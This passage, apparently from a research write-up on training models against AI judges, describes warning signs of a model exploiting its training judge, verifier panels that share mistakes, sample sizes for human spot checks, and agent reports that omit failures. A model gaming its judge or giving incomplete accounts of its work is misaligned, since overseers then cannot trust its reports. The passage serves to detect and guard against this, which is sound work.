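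Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write answers with the rubric in view, then measured how likely it would have been to write them without it. In all four main runs, this measure peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score, while the training judge's score kept rising until the end or close to it. Under the weak judge, a trainer could have used the peak to decide when to stop. Nobody seems to have tried this measure on reports about logs.

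Models from different companies can make the same mistake, and Mahmoud and colleagues don't rule this out for their panel. Review by people who know the code is the best protection, but their time is scarce, so the trainer should give them a random sample of the claims that both verifiers accepted. If 5% of those claims are false, checking 59 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% between two stages of training takes more than 400 checks at each stage, so occasional spot checks can reveal a new kind of exploit but are too few to measure its growth.

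For some of the cases, reviewers should read the log and write down what they would want to know before they open the report. Otherwise they will check only the claims the agent chose to make, and a report that omits failures will look fine.
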